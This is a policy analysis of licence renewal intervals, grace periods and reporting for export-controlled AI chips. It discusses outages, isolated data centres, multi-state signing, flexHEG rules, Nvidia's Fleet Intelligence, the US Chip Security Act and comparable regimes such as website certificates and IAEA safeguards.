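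The waits between a chip's attempts to make contact need an upper limit. If a chip doubled its wait each time, starting from one minute, it would try at minute 511 and not again until minute 1,023. After a 14.5-hour outage, it would make contact two and a half hours after the authority came back online. With a limit of one hour per wait, it would do so within an hour.

How long a chip waits also depends on the order in which the authority answers. Suppose the authority can handle twice its normal load and has been offline for 14.5 hours. Clearing the backlog takes another 14.5 hours. If it answers in order of arrival, no chip waits longer than the outage, but if it answers in random order, a chip could wait almost twice as long. Answering the chips closest to locking first would be even better, if the authority can trust their meter readings.

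Staggered expiry dates spread the authority's workload and prevent all chips from locking at once. But they are harmful within a single training job. If 16,384 chips have daily licences with evenly staggered expiries, one licence expires about every five seconds. During an outage at the authority, the job would stop almost as soon as the grace period ended, even though most of its chips could run for hours longer.

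Licences for chips that work on the same job should therefore expire together, while those for different jobs expire at different times. With daily licences and a one-hour grace period, a 14.5-hour outage would stop 56% of large jobs instead of all of them. The owner has to start renewing well before the shared deadline. In the embedded design, a job of 16,384 chips needs about 16 million licences, which would take nearly four hours at 1,160 per second. Scheduling is also harder when owners move chips between jobs.

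### Duplicate servers and signing keys

A second set of servers somewhere else protects the authority well against a fire or a power cut, as long as the backup has its own power, network and database. In October 2025, Amazon's customer support site switched to another region as planned, but invalid account data then caused trouble. Redshift customers around the world could not log in with certain credentials for about an hour and a half, because the software in every region called a service in Virginia.

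Duplicates can also share a software error. The AWS outage began in a system that had three independent copies for safety. One copy was slow and overwrote a newer list of network addresses with an old one. Another copy then deleted the old list as outdated, which left the database without any address. Google's London site had emergency generators, but according to Financial Express, a control fault prevented them from taking over when the batteries ran down. An authority therefore has to test its backups regularly and should run different software on some of them.

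Each extra licence server also needs access to a signing key, and a thief with that key could issue unlimited licences. But if the authority keeps too few copies, it might lose the key altogether. Petrie warns that destroying all the keys would disable the chips permanently, because the matching public key is part of their circuits. A grace period would not prevent this. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places, in hardware built to protect keys. Petrie also suggests using separate keys for different batches of chips in case a key is stolen, which would limit the damage from a lost key too.

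Sharing the authority among governments can make it more or less reliable, depending on how many must sign. Suppose each of three regulators is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others:

| Signatures needed | Time without new licences per year |
|---|---|
| One particular regulator | 88 hours |
| Any two of three | 2.6 hours |
| All three | 260 hours |

Requiring signatures from any two of three regulators protects against both a single stolen key and a single failed regulator. Requiring all three to sign would triple the downtime compared with one regulator. These figures cover only technical failures and would be too optimistic if the regulators used the same cloud provider.

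### Spare licences and emergency channels

In the firmware design, spare licences are especially useful during an outage because, unlike the current allowance, they survive a restart. One spare daily licence would cover a single restart during most of the cloud outages in the table, but a spare monthly licence would give a violator another month.

If the network fails but the authority still works, licences can travel by satellite or courier, as Petrie suggests. In the embedded design, the nonces from 100,000 chips would fit on a memory stick, but they have to reach the authority before it can send licences back. A courier who needs a day in each direction would take at least two days, so chips with a one-day grace period might lock before the courier returned. The firmware design uses numbered licences, which need only a one-way trip.

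The emergency channel must not depend on the service that has just failed. Petrie's simplest method for isolated chips is to send requests by email, but the Microsoft outage of November 2026 took down email at businesses and government agencies in several countries. During Iran's internet shutdown, phone lines were also dead at times, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iranians are back online after a months-long shutdown* (2026). A satellite link set up in advance would probably be faster than a courier, but a government that shuts down the internet may also forbid satellite links.

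Emergency channels do not have to be secure, because the chip checks the signature on each licence however it arrives. The authority must still decide whether to grant each request, and it may have less evidence than usual if the normal reports cannot get through. A smuggler could claim a network failure to obtain a licence without a location check. The authority could issue short emergency licences, for example for three days, so that honest owners can keep working while it investigates. If the claim was false, each three-day licence would delay the lock by up to three days.

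## Can isolated data centres take part, and who gains the power to stop chips?

Some data centres are "air-gapped", meaning they have no network connection to the outside world. Their owners do this to protect a model's weights from theft or because the work is a state secret. People can still deliver licences to the chips by hand, but isolation limits how often the chips can renew them and how much the authority learns from each renewal.

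### Getting licences in and requests out

The simplest channel is a courier with a memory stick. Numbered licences, as in Petrie's firmware design, only have to be carried in, so nothing has to leave the site. If a courier arrives every day, the chips can run on daily licences, however long the journey takes. The journey does delay a stop, because licences already in transit when the authority decides to stop the chips will still work.

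With nonces, a server inside the site collects all the chips' requests and usage reports in one file. Staff check the file, and the courier takes it to the authority and returns with the licences. A chip must receive the answer to one nonce before it can use the next, so it can renew its licence at most once per round trip.

The reports are also out of date by the time the licences arrive. Suppose the server collects requests every 7 days, the round trip takes 2 days and the grace period is 3 days. The owner starts a violation right after the collection on day 0. The new licences, which the authority signed because the report was clean, arrive on day 2, just as the old ones run out, and last until day 9. If the owner sends no further requests, the chips lock on day 12:

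stopping latency = time between collections + round trip + G

At a site with a live connection and the same 7-day interval, the chips would lock on day 10.

The outgoing file is a security problem because nonces are random numbers, which a reviewer can't tell apart from encrypted secrets. For 100,000 chips of the embedded design, the nonces come to about a gigabyte per renewal. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up about 1,000 gigabytes, so an insider could smuggle it out in about 1,000 renewals. That would take less than three years with daily renewals and more than 80 with monthly ones. A password or a short document would fit into a single file. A site that fears leaks therefore has good reason to want long intervals between renewals.

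Frequent renewals by hand also burden staff, so *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests using data diodes, which are hardware that passes data in only one direction. One example is an optical fibre with a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. A diode pointing inwards can deliver licences every hour, and nothing can leak out through it. The sender gets no confirmation, so it should send each file several times. Nonces would still have to leave the data centre by another route.

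The next table assumes that a courier takes one day in each direction.

| Channel | What leaves the site | Shortest renewal interval |
|---|---|---|
| Courier in, numbered licences | nothing | 1 day, if a courier comes daily |
| Courier out and in, nonces | nonces and reports | 2 days |
| Courier out, data diode in, nonces | nonces and reports | 1 day |
| Data diode in, numbered licences | nothing | minutes |
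| Live connection | requests and reports | minutes |

The chip's memory may limit how often it can receive a new licence more than the delivery channel does. If a chip's spare fuse bits allow only one new licence every 18 days, a data diode would offer little advantage over a fortnightly courier.

If no data leaves the site, the authority can stop the chips quickly but cannot see what they are doing. With daily licences and a one-day grace period, it can stop chips behind a data diode in about two days. But if inspectors visit every three months, a violation could go undetected for three months. The authority would also have to wait for an inspection to get the proof of use that prevents stockpiling.

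An authority could instead place a sealed signing device inside the site and give it a month's supply of licences. The chips would renew with this device every day, so a chip stolen from the site would lock within a day, plus any grace period. The site's owner could still run every chip for the whole month, because the device would keep signing until its supply ran out. A smaller supply would shorten the time the owner could run the chips against the authority's wishes.

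### Why location checks need a live connection

A location check that times a signal's return works only if the chip answers at once. A reply that a courier delivers the next day could have come from anywhere on Earth. A data diode doesn't help, because it passes data in only one direction and the signal has to travel both ways.

Methods that need no reply are easier to fake. According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), satellite positioning can be accurate to about 3 metres, but equipment that costs around $200 can imitate the signal, and the real signal may be too weak to get through a data centre's walls. Nearby phone masts and wireless routers can locate a device to within 50 to 500 metres, but a determined owner can manipulate these readings too, and the chip would probably need an antenna. Timed signals locate a chip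 only to within 10 to 1,000 kilometres, but IAPS still prefers them because they are the hardest of the three to fake.

A trusted server inside the isolated site could time the chips' replies over the local network, and a courier could carry the signed results out of the site. But this proves only that the chips are near the server, so inspectors would have to seal the server in place and check the seal regularly.

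The other solution is to send people to check the chips. According to CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, the proposed US bill of that name, which covers tracking of exported chips, would let isolated sites use on-site audits or inventories, or a certificate from a US-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips. Checks could then be no more frequent than the visits, which would probably be months apart for most sites.

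Exemptions matter more if the authority also uses "region locking", which IAPS describes as a possible next step. A region-locked chip stops, or loses some of its capabilities, if nobody can verify its location. Every isolated site would need an exemption, which would give smugglers a strong incentive to claim that their chips were at one.

### The power to stop chips by doing nothing

Whoever renews the licences can stop the chips by not renewing them. Chips that can run offline for less time stop sooner. Stopping them takes up to four days in the short case described earlier and up to 44 days in the long one.

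Those days also give the owner time to respond. A company or foreign government whose renewals have stopped can use that time to negotiate, go to court or move important work to other chips. Shorter limits therefore weaken the position of honest owners as well as violators.

Advocates of licensing want the power to stop chips because it works even on chips that nobody can find. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe a "missing chips problem", in which a government that has signed an agreement reports some chips as lost and then uses them in secret. Other governments may never learn whether the chips were really lost, but this matters much less if they can refuse to renew the licences, because the chips will lock when their licences expire. Shorter licences reduce the amount of computing the chips can do before then.

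Speed would matter most if a state could gain a decisive advantage, or cause a catastrophe, by breaking the rules for a short time. Aarne and Petrie conclude that, with nearly continuous monitoring, the state would have to finish within hours, which they do not find particularly plausible at present. They suspect that an agreement based only on verification would be more stable than one enforced by every chip. If one state cheated under the first kind, the others could stop complying immediately. Under the second, a state that had secretly disabled enforcement on its own chips could build up a lead while its rivals were still looking for a way to do the same.

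This argument favours fast detection over a fast lock. It is less convincing for smuggled chips, whose owners have no agreement to lose.

### The dispute over kill switches

In July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over the H20, a chip designed for Chinese data centres within the limits of US export rules. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* reports that the regulator demanded documentation of an alleged backdoor, a hidden way past a product's security. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed that the chips could be tracked and shut down remotely.

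The accusation alone does not show that the H20 had such functions, and Nvidia denied it. But Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that US proposals to track exported chips had added to China's concerns. If so, a proposal can reduce foreign trust in a manufacturer before anyone has built the mechanism.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, responded in early August. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) describes his statement as an attempt to reassure regulators and the public. In Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, Reber rejects any built-in control that could disable a chip remotely. He compares such a kill switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake, and argues that it would create a single point of failure, help hackers and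 undermine trust in American technology.

Reber's historical example is the Clipper Chip, a US encryption device from 1993 with built-in access for the government. A researcher at AT&T found a serious flaw in that access in 1994, and only one commercial phone ever used the chip, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

Not all of Reber's objections apply to renewable licences. He is writing about controls that work without the user's knowledge and consent, whereas owners would know about a licence and request every renewal themselves. An attacker also couldn't forge a command to stop a chip, because a chip that locks when renewals stop has no stop command. The parking brake comparison is harder to dismiss, since owners would need someone else's continuing permission to use a product they had bought. The authority's servers would also still be a single point of failure. An attacker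 who took them over could halt renewals everywhere, with the same effect as an accidental outage.

Industry groups have raised further objections. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that attackers could exploit a licensing mechanism to disable American chips and the systems that depend on them. In health care, this could endanger lives if no backup took over. Old chips might remain vulnerable long after the rules changed. The extra components would use power and slightly slow the chips, and foreign buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers. In July 2025, trade bodies including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked Congress for a full technical review before it passed any law.

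The number of buyers who would leave is uncertain. Transformer noted in 2025 that Chinese competitors such as Huawei were still far behind in quality and scale. That gap limits the short-term loss of sales, but it would not stop other governments from investing in alternatives.

Supporters of the bill reply that location checks do not need a lock. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, points out that the bill explicitly does not require features that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". A chip in the wrong country would fail its location check but keep working. The software would locate the chip to within about 50 miles without reading its data, and companies would notify the government only if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. The CAIS Action Fund also argues that location checks would increase exports, because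 a government that can't track chips has to restrict sales to whole regions.

This is a good answer to critics of location checks, but it does not help the case for licences, which include a lock by design. Critics may also worry about later measures, because the Senate version of the bill would have two government departments study ways to modify the functions of illegally acquired chips, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy.

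Nvidia is open to some reporting. Reber accepts monitoring software that works with the user's knowledge and consent. In November 2026 the company went further and required some foreign cloud providers to use its Fleet Intelligence tool (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The bill was still before Congress in December 2026 (The Korea Times, 2026, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*).

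A compromise that allows reports but no locks would remove the upper limit on the stopping latency.

### Requiring several signatures

Countries that would not let a foreign authority control their chips might agree to share control. Suppose n states each hold a key, and a licence needs signatures from k of them. A thief then has to steal k keys to forge licences, while n − k + 1 states have to refuse before renewals stop. These two numbers always add up to n + 1, so each step that makes theft harder also makes it easier to block renewals. With five states:

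| Signatures needed | Keys a thief must steal | States that must refuse to stop renewals |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

As a safeguard against abuse, Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of several major states could be enough to keep chips running. All of those states would then have to agree before anyone's chips stopped. But a friendly government could keep a violator's chips running indefinitely, and anyone who stole one key could forge licences. The arrangement doesn't suit an authority that wants to revoke licences quickly.

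If every state has to sign, any one of them can stop everyone's chips by refusing. A state could threaten this to win concessions, and the others would have to respond before their chips reached the offline time limit, within days in the short case. The threat would be most dangerous from a state that had secretly freed its own chips from the signing requirement, because they would keep running if it carried out the threat.

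Aarne and Petrie discuss this problem mainly for updates to the rules stored on chips. Their solution uses two quorums, so that new rules need every state's signature, but a smaller group, perhaps a majority, can extend the current rules if negotiations fail. This prevents any state from imposing new rules on the others, or from shutting down their chips by refusing to sign.

The extensions create a loophole of their own. After all states have agreed on stricter rules, a few of them could secretly extend the old rules for their own data centres. If each extension lasts three months, one extra signature round gives them three more months under the old rules. Aarne and Petrie consider several remedies:

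- Require more signatures for an extension. If there are only three blocs, though, even a majority rule lets two of them hold the third to ransom.
- Have chips prove that they run the new version and can't go back to the old one. A state could still claim that some chips had been lost in transit.
- Keep each state's signing key in a secure device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions. How to build such a system is still an open research question.

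Secret signatures are also hard to rule out afterwards. According to *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a state can easily prove that it signed something by showing the signature, but to prove that it did not, it would probably need evidence from every device that holds its key.

An authority could also set two quorums for licences, such as four signatures out of five for normal licences and two out of five for short emergency ones. No single state could then forge a licence or stop the chips, but any two could keep a violator's chips running on emergency licences unless the rules limited how many they could issue.

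### Rules that the chip checks itself

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) would reduce the authority's power by giving it fewer decisions to make about individual owners, because the chip's own hardware checks whether each job follows a set of agreed rules. The two main parts are a guarantee processor, a small separate computer that monitors the AI chip's work, and a secure enclosure that shows signs of tampering or disables the chip if someone tries to open it.

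One such rule could limit each training run to 10<sup>26</sup> operations. With ordinary reporting, the authority might learn of a larger run up to T days after it crossed the limit. With flexHEG, the chips add up their operations and stop when the total reaches the limit. If the check works, the authority doesn't need a report to stop this violation, and a shorter reporting interval would add little. The owner can also get a signed certificate that the job followed the rules, without revealing the model.

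*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo on the idea, argues that local checks would make chip registries, location checks and even human inspections unnecessary. Aarne and Petrie, however, expect that inspectors would still have to look for tampering. They also expect that the rules would miss some harmful uses, because the harm in those cases depends on what people do with the results of a computation.

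The rules also need regular updates, because engineers may find a bug or developers may invent a training method that the rules don't cover. Aarne and Petrie therefore give each version an expiry date, after which the chip locks unless it has received a new version or an extension. They suggest a lifetime of about one month at first and longer, for example three months, once the firmware is stable. The lifetimes might have to shorten again if AI development sped up.

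*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* describes a way to withdraw outdated rules through licences. Each licence sets the lowest version number that the chip may run, and a chip with an older version will not work. As with revocation, an owner who has just renewed can keep using the old version for the licence period plus the grace period.

With three-month licences and a 14-day grace period, this comes to about 104 days. If a flaw in the old rules allowed unlimited training, 100,000 H100s could do about 3.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time at 40% utilisation. A state could also wait until its rivals had installed stricter rules, then be the only one still able to break them for the rest of the period. So flexHEG could make frequent reports less important, but the authority would still have to choose how long a disconnected chip may run.

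Updates would suit isolated data centres because all chips of the same type can use the same file, which a courier or a data diode can bring in without any nonces going out. Unlike an individual licence, a common update can't single out one owner. But states could write a rule that mainly affected one country, for example by slowing down a type of chip that few other countries use. If a common update expired before its replacement was ready, chips everywhere could lock at the same time.

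Voluntary updates would avoid such a lock, but owners would install only the ones that gave them more freedom, and the authority could never withdraw a rule that turned out to be too weak.

A less drastic option is a fallback mode, which Aarne and Petrie call a baseline ruleset. A chip whose rules had expired could still run any job in a small cluster with slow outside connections, and perhaps keep running models already approved as safe. A missed update would then interrupt a large training run but not a hospital's existing AI system, so the authority could set shorter update periods with less risk to honest owners.

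Nobody could revoke the fallback mode. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that if the mode had a security flaw, the authority could not fix it without the owners' cooperation. The permitted level of computing would also be hard to choose, since a high one would weaken the rules and a very low one would make the chip little more useful than a locked one. Aarne and Petrie expect the fallback mode to be too difficult for early versions of flexHEG, so the first such chips would probably lock completely when their rules expired.

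## What intervals do existing products, laws and monitoring regimes use?

The closest existing product to on-chip reporting is Fleet Intelligence, a free Nvidia service for monitoring data-centre chips. It sends some data every minute by default, but a chip keeps running no matter how long the service receives nothing from it. Nvidia introduced the service in 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). By the end of November, Nvidia said the service covered more than 100,000 GPUs.

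### How often Fleet Intelligence reports

The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server that contains GPUs. The agent reads data from the chips and sends them to Nvidia's cloud service. Nvidia's *Configuration*, a technical guide to the agent, lists three separate intervals:

- The agent sends telemetry, such as temperature, power draw and utilisation, every minute. The operator can choose any interval from one second to 24 hours.
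- It runs an inventory every hour. The shortest interval allowed is five minutes.
- It runs an attestation every 24 hours, again with a minimum of five minutes.

The guide gives no maximum for inventory or attestation, and the operator can switch either of them off.

These intervals put little strain on the servers that receive the reports. With eight GPUs and one agent per server, 100,000 GPUs need 12,500 agents, which together send about 208 telemetry reports a second. One attestation per GPU per day adds about one a second. If every GPU attested at the five-minute minimum interval, there would be about 333 attestations a second, fewer than the 1,160 licences a second that Petrie's embedded design would need for the same number of chips on daily licences.

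Attestation is the part an owner would find hardest to fake. The GPU measures its own firmware and settings and signs the result. A remote Nvidia service then compares the result with the expected values and returns a pass or a fail. Nvidia says attestation works only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. Fleet Intelligence can monitor but not attest chips from the older Hopper generation, such as the H100.

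Passing attestation shows that the GPU is genuine and its firmware is unaltered, but not what the GPU has been computing. Utilisation figures give some idea of that, but Nvidia describes signatures only for attestation, so an operator who controls the server could perhaps change these figures before they leave the data centre. The agent is open source, which lets customers check what it collects but would also make it easier to write a copy that reports false data.

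Telemetry can also have gaps. By default, each report covers the last minute, and the agent retries a failed transmission up to three times. It stores a day of data on the server, but the guide does not say whether it sends that data automatically after a long outage. The reporting interval and the period each report covers are separate settings. If an operator set the interval to 24 hours but left the period at one minute, each daily report would apparently cover only one of the day's 1,440 minutes. A cumulative meter would not have this problem, because each reading would include all the work done since the last one.

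For sites without a connection, the agent has an offline mode that writes telemetry to files for a set length of time. Staff could carry these files out, much like the usage reports from an isolated data centre. The files would not help with location checks, because the method an Nvidia official described also relies on signal delays, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*.

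Nvidia describes the agent as read-only, meaning it collects data but does not change the server's settings. This fits the company's opposition to kill switches. Under the default settings, Nvidia could notice within minutes that a server had stopped reporting, but nothing would lock its chips.

### Nvidia's requirement for foreign cloud providers

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out computing power for AI) outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence. They are to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for audits by the US Commerce Department, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

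Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026) reports that the start date of Nvidia's requirement, the chip generations covered and the consequences of refusing were all unknown. According to TecnoAndroid, Nvidia had not explained exactly how it would check locations, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says the company had disclosed no enforcement procedure or penalty. None of these reports mentions a required reporting interval or a rule against changing the default settings, so a provider that switched attestation from daily to monthly might still comply.

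Audit frequency could matter more than the agent's settings. If Commerce officials see the data only during audits, and nobody alerts them in between, the audit interval replaces T in the formula for detection latency. With annual audits, the government could take a year to notice that chips had disappeared the day after an audit, even if Nvidia's service stopped receiving data from them within a minute. The stored records would at least help auditors work out when the chips disappeared. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, but the reports don't say how often.

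Location reports, however frequent, would not detect a neocloud that keeps every chip in a permitted country but rents them over the internet to a company that is not allowed to buy them. New Commerce Department rules on such remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, TecnoAndroid reports, and Nvidia says it will apply them worldwide. To enforce the rules, the authority would need to know who is using the chips.

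### What the Chip Security Act requires

The US Chip Security Act would require some form of tracking for advanced data-centre chips that companies export or move between foreign countries, but not for chips in the United States. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had cleared the bill for inclusion in the annual defence bill with minimal changes, Eastland reported for Bloomberg, citing unnamed sources. Congress had not yet released or voted on the final text.

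Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a detailed version on 28 June. It accepts several methods of showing that a chip has not gone to a prohibited destination:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic attestations by a company that keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, usually one with its headquarters in the United States
- location checks in which the chip exchanges signals with a trusted server
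- other methods, or combinations of methods, that the Secretary of Commerce considers reliable

An attestation in this list is a company's statement that it can account for its chips, not a message that a chip has signed.

The June version does not define "periodic" or set a frequency for location checks. The Commerce Department would have to issue final rules within a year of enactment, and could set different requirements for different regions and companies. If the president signed the bill at the end of December 2026, proposed rules would be due in late September 2027 and final rules by the end of that year.

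The frequency will largely determine how effective the law is. Suppose smugglers remove 1,000 H100s from a foreign data centre the day after an annual audit. At 40% utilisation, the chips could do about 1.2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations before the next audit, which is more than the EU threshold. With monthly audits, the figure would be about 10<sup>24</sup>.

In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Laiba Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, also objects to the word "periodic". Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because otherwise the site can move incriminating items before the auditors arrive. The objection is convincing for physical visits. An owner who has lent out 1,000 chips needs time to bring them back, so a surprise visit could reveal that they are missing. A surprise request to a chip lacks this advantage if the owner can disconnect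 the chip at once.

The June version allows something like a grace period. The final rule may require companies to tell the Commerce Department's export-control office when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, but the rule would first have to give them "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. If location checks happen every T days and companies get G days for repairs, the office would hear of a missing chip within T + G days. The reporting requirement was mandatory in the March version, which Rehman quotes, but optional by June.

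Some repair time is necessary because the office would otherwise receive many false alarms. If a million chips abroad were checked daily and one check in 10,000 failed, the office would receive 100 notices a day. Companies could resolve most of these on their own if the cause was a cable or a software update. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would add work for only ten full-time employees, who would also write regulations and process licence applications. With so few people, the time to analyse and decide, D, could easily exceed the interval between checks.

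The Act would not require a lock, but the June version does not expressly forbid one. It also does not direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical hardware changes, so the first rules would probably rely on software, firmware and people.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), which shows edits to the original bill, includes a study of ways to verify workloads and to modify illegally acquired chips. The June 2026 version mentions neither, although the Secretary could still study other methods of preventing unauthorised use. It schedules a first assessment of stronger mechanisms within two years of enactment and allows up to two more years to make them compulsory. If the bill were enacted at the end of 2026, some of these mechanisms might not become compulsory until the end of 2030.

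Industry and Congress have disagreed about whether tracking is feasible. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia's decision a few weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more plausible, at least for recent chips with a network connection.

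### Foster's licences and proposals for international agreements

Foster wants a further law to deal with chips that have already been diverted. Infobae reports that he announced he would propose compulsory licences for operating advanced processors in 2027, and that each processor would have to verify its licence before going online. In May 2025 he had suggested that chips should not start without the proper export licence, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*.

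Neither article specifies how long the licences would last, and the timing of the chip's checks would matter just as much. If a chip checks only before going online, an owner can avoid the check by keeping the chip offline. If it checks only at start-up, an owner can avoid the next check by not restarting it. In the 32,000-GPU Meta job described earlier, the average server had an interruption only about every 435 days. Routine maintenance would normally cause more restarts than that, but a violator could postpone it.

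A licence can limit how long a diverted chip runs only if it expires while the chip is working. Petrie's daily and monthly licences do this. Foster's proposal could eventually do the same, but its announcement gives no licence length or expiry rule, so it does not yet limit how long a chip can run offline.

No international agreement in force sets a reporting interval for AI chips. The closest figures come from researchers' proposals. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the rules on chips expire after one to three months, and Shavit proposes inspections that should catch a forbidden training run within 30 days. Both proposals use intervals of months, while Fleet Intelligence uses intervals of minutes and hours. The difference is less significant than it appears, because frequent telemetry costs a cloud provider very little, whereas an inspection or a lock can be expensive.

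### How other systems chose their intervals

Other industries limit how long a person or machine may go without reporting or renewing a permission. The next table compares some of these limits with those of the two chip-tracking schemes.

| System | Interval | Permitted silence | Consequence | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet Intelligence, default settings | 1 minute, 1 hour or 24 hours, depending on the data | No limit stated | None for the chip | Maintenance, and since November 2026 also export audits |
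| Chip Security Act, June 2026 version | "Periodic" for audits and company attestations; none given for location checks | "Reasonable time" to verify or repair | Possibly a notice to the government | To detect smuggling |
| Nvidia licences for virtual GPUs | 1 day by default | Until the licence expires | The software slows the virtual GPU | To make sure that customers pay |
| Website certificates | At most 200 days, falling to 47 in 2029 | Until the certificate expires | Browsers warn visitors | To limit the use of stolen keys and outdated information |
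| Nuclear material | Detection within 1 month, 3 months or 1 year | No general allowance | Inspectors report the problem; no automatic stop | The time needed to make weapon parts |
| EU fishing vessels, 2011 rules | 2 hours | 12 hours before the authority must contact the vessel | Reports by hand; the vessel may not leave port again until the transmitter works | To follow vessels that can move quickly |

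#### Software licences

Nvidia's virtual GPU software divides one physical GPU among several virtual machines. Each virtual machine borrows a licence from a server, for one day by default. It tries to renew the licence well before it expires, so a short network failure has no effect. If the licence does expire, the software reduces the performance of the virtual GPU instead of shutting down the machine.

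A virtual machine that starts without a licence runs at full performance for 20 minutes before the software slows it down. After 24 hours, the limits become much stricter. This is less strict than Petrie's embedded design. An office that wants its design software to run smoothly has little reason to restart every 20 minutes, but on an AI chip the same scheme would allow the repeated restarts described earlier.

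The comparison is weakest on enforcement. The restriction applies to Nvidia's virtual GPU software, so a customer can still use the physical GPU without it. Customers can also run the licence server on their own isolated network, because Nvidia mainly wants to count paid licences. A chip authority could not leave an unsealed licence server with an owner it was trying to control. The one-day interval is therefore evidence that companies can tolerate frequent automatic renewals, but not that a daily lock would stop a determined violator.

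#### Website certificates

A website certificate is a signed file that helps a browser check that it has reached the real site. Certificate authorities, which issue the certificates, and browser makers agree on a maximum lifetime. The limit was 398 days until March 2026, when it fell to 200. It is due to fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029.

The reason is similar to the case for short chip licences. An issuer can cancel a certificate if someone steals the website's private key, but browsers do not always learn of the cancellation, whereas an expiry date works without the browser receiving any message. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit issuer, also offers certificates that last only 160 hours, or just under seven days.

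There is no grace period after a certificate expires, so a careful website renews it early. With a 47-day certificate and a renewal every 31 days, the site always has at least 16 days left in which to fix a failed renewal. The earlier formula for chips that renew early gives the same total:

time always in hand + time between renewals = 16 + 31 = 47 days

Website owners have had several years to prepare for shorter certificate lifetimes, because renewing by hand every month would be tedious and many owners must first automate it. Aarne and Petrie propose the opposite order for chip rules, starting with short lifetimes. For ordinary chip licences, starting with longer lifetimes and shortening them gradually seems safer, because a failed renewal could stop a large cluster.

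However, a browser checks the expiry date independently, using its own clock, and a website's owner cannot change how millions of visitors' browsers behave. A disconnected chip has to enforce the expiry date on itself, against an owner who may have physical access to it. A website can also switch to another issuer if its usual one fails, whereas chip owners might have only one authority. When a certificate expires, visitors only see a warning, and the web server keeps working.

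#### Nuclear inspections

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets goals for how soon its inspectors should detect that a state has diverted enough material for a bomb. The usual goals are one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium and highly enriched uranium in spent fuel, and one year for low-enriched uranium. These goals correspond to limits on detection time, not to a reporting interval, and the IAEA has no fixed deadline after which a nuclear plant stops.

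The goals depend on how long a state would need to turn the material into weapon parts. The IAEA estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and roughly three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. For plutonium metal, the detection goal of one month is longer than the estimated conversion time, so even a successful inspection might come after the parts were finished. The goal is still useful because a state that expects detection within weeks may decide against the attempt, and because making a usable weapon requires other steps.

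The IAEA has also relaxed its goal for spent fuel from three months to one year in some countries where it has found no sign of undeclared material. The Chip Security Act would likewise let the Commerce Department treat regions and companies differently. Cameras and seals record what happens between IAEA inspections, and a log on a chip could similarly make up for infrequent contact.

For chips, the equivalent of conversion time would be the time needed to complete a dangerous training run, which depends heavily on how many chips the owner has. At 40% utilisation, a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes about 293 days on 1,000 H100s, 29 days on 10,000, and less than three days on 100,000. By contrast, a state with ten times as much plutonium does not finish its first bomb ten times sooner. A one-month goal could therefore leave ample time to detect a run at a small data centre but be too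 long for a large one. Newer chips and better training methods will also shorten the time needed to reach the same result, whereas the physics of plutonium does not change.

#### Fishing vessels

Fishing authorities use satellite transmitters to check whether vessels enter closed waters. The EU's 2011 rules required a position report at least once every two hours. A vessel at 10 knots covers 20 nautical miles in two hours, so it could enter a closed area between reports but not get very far.

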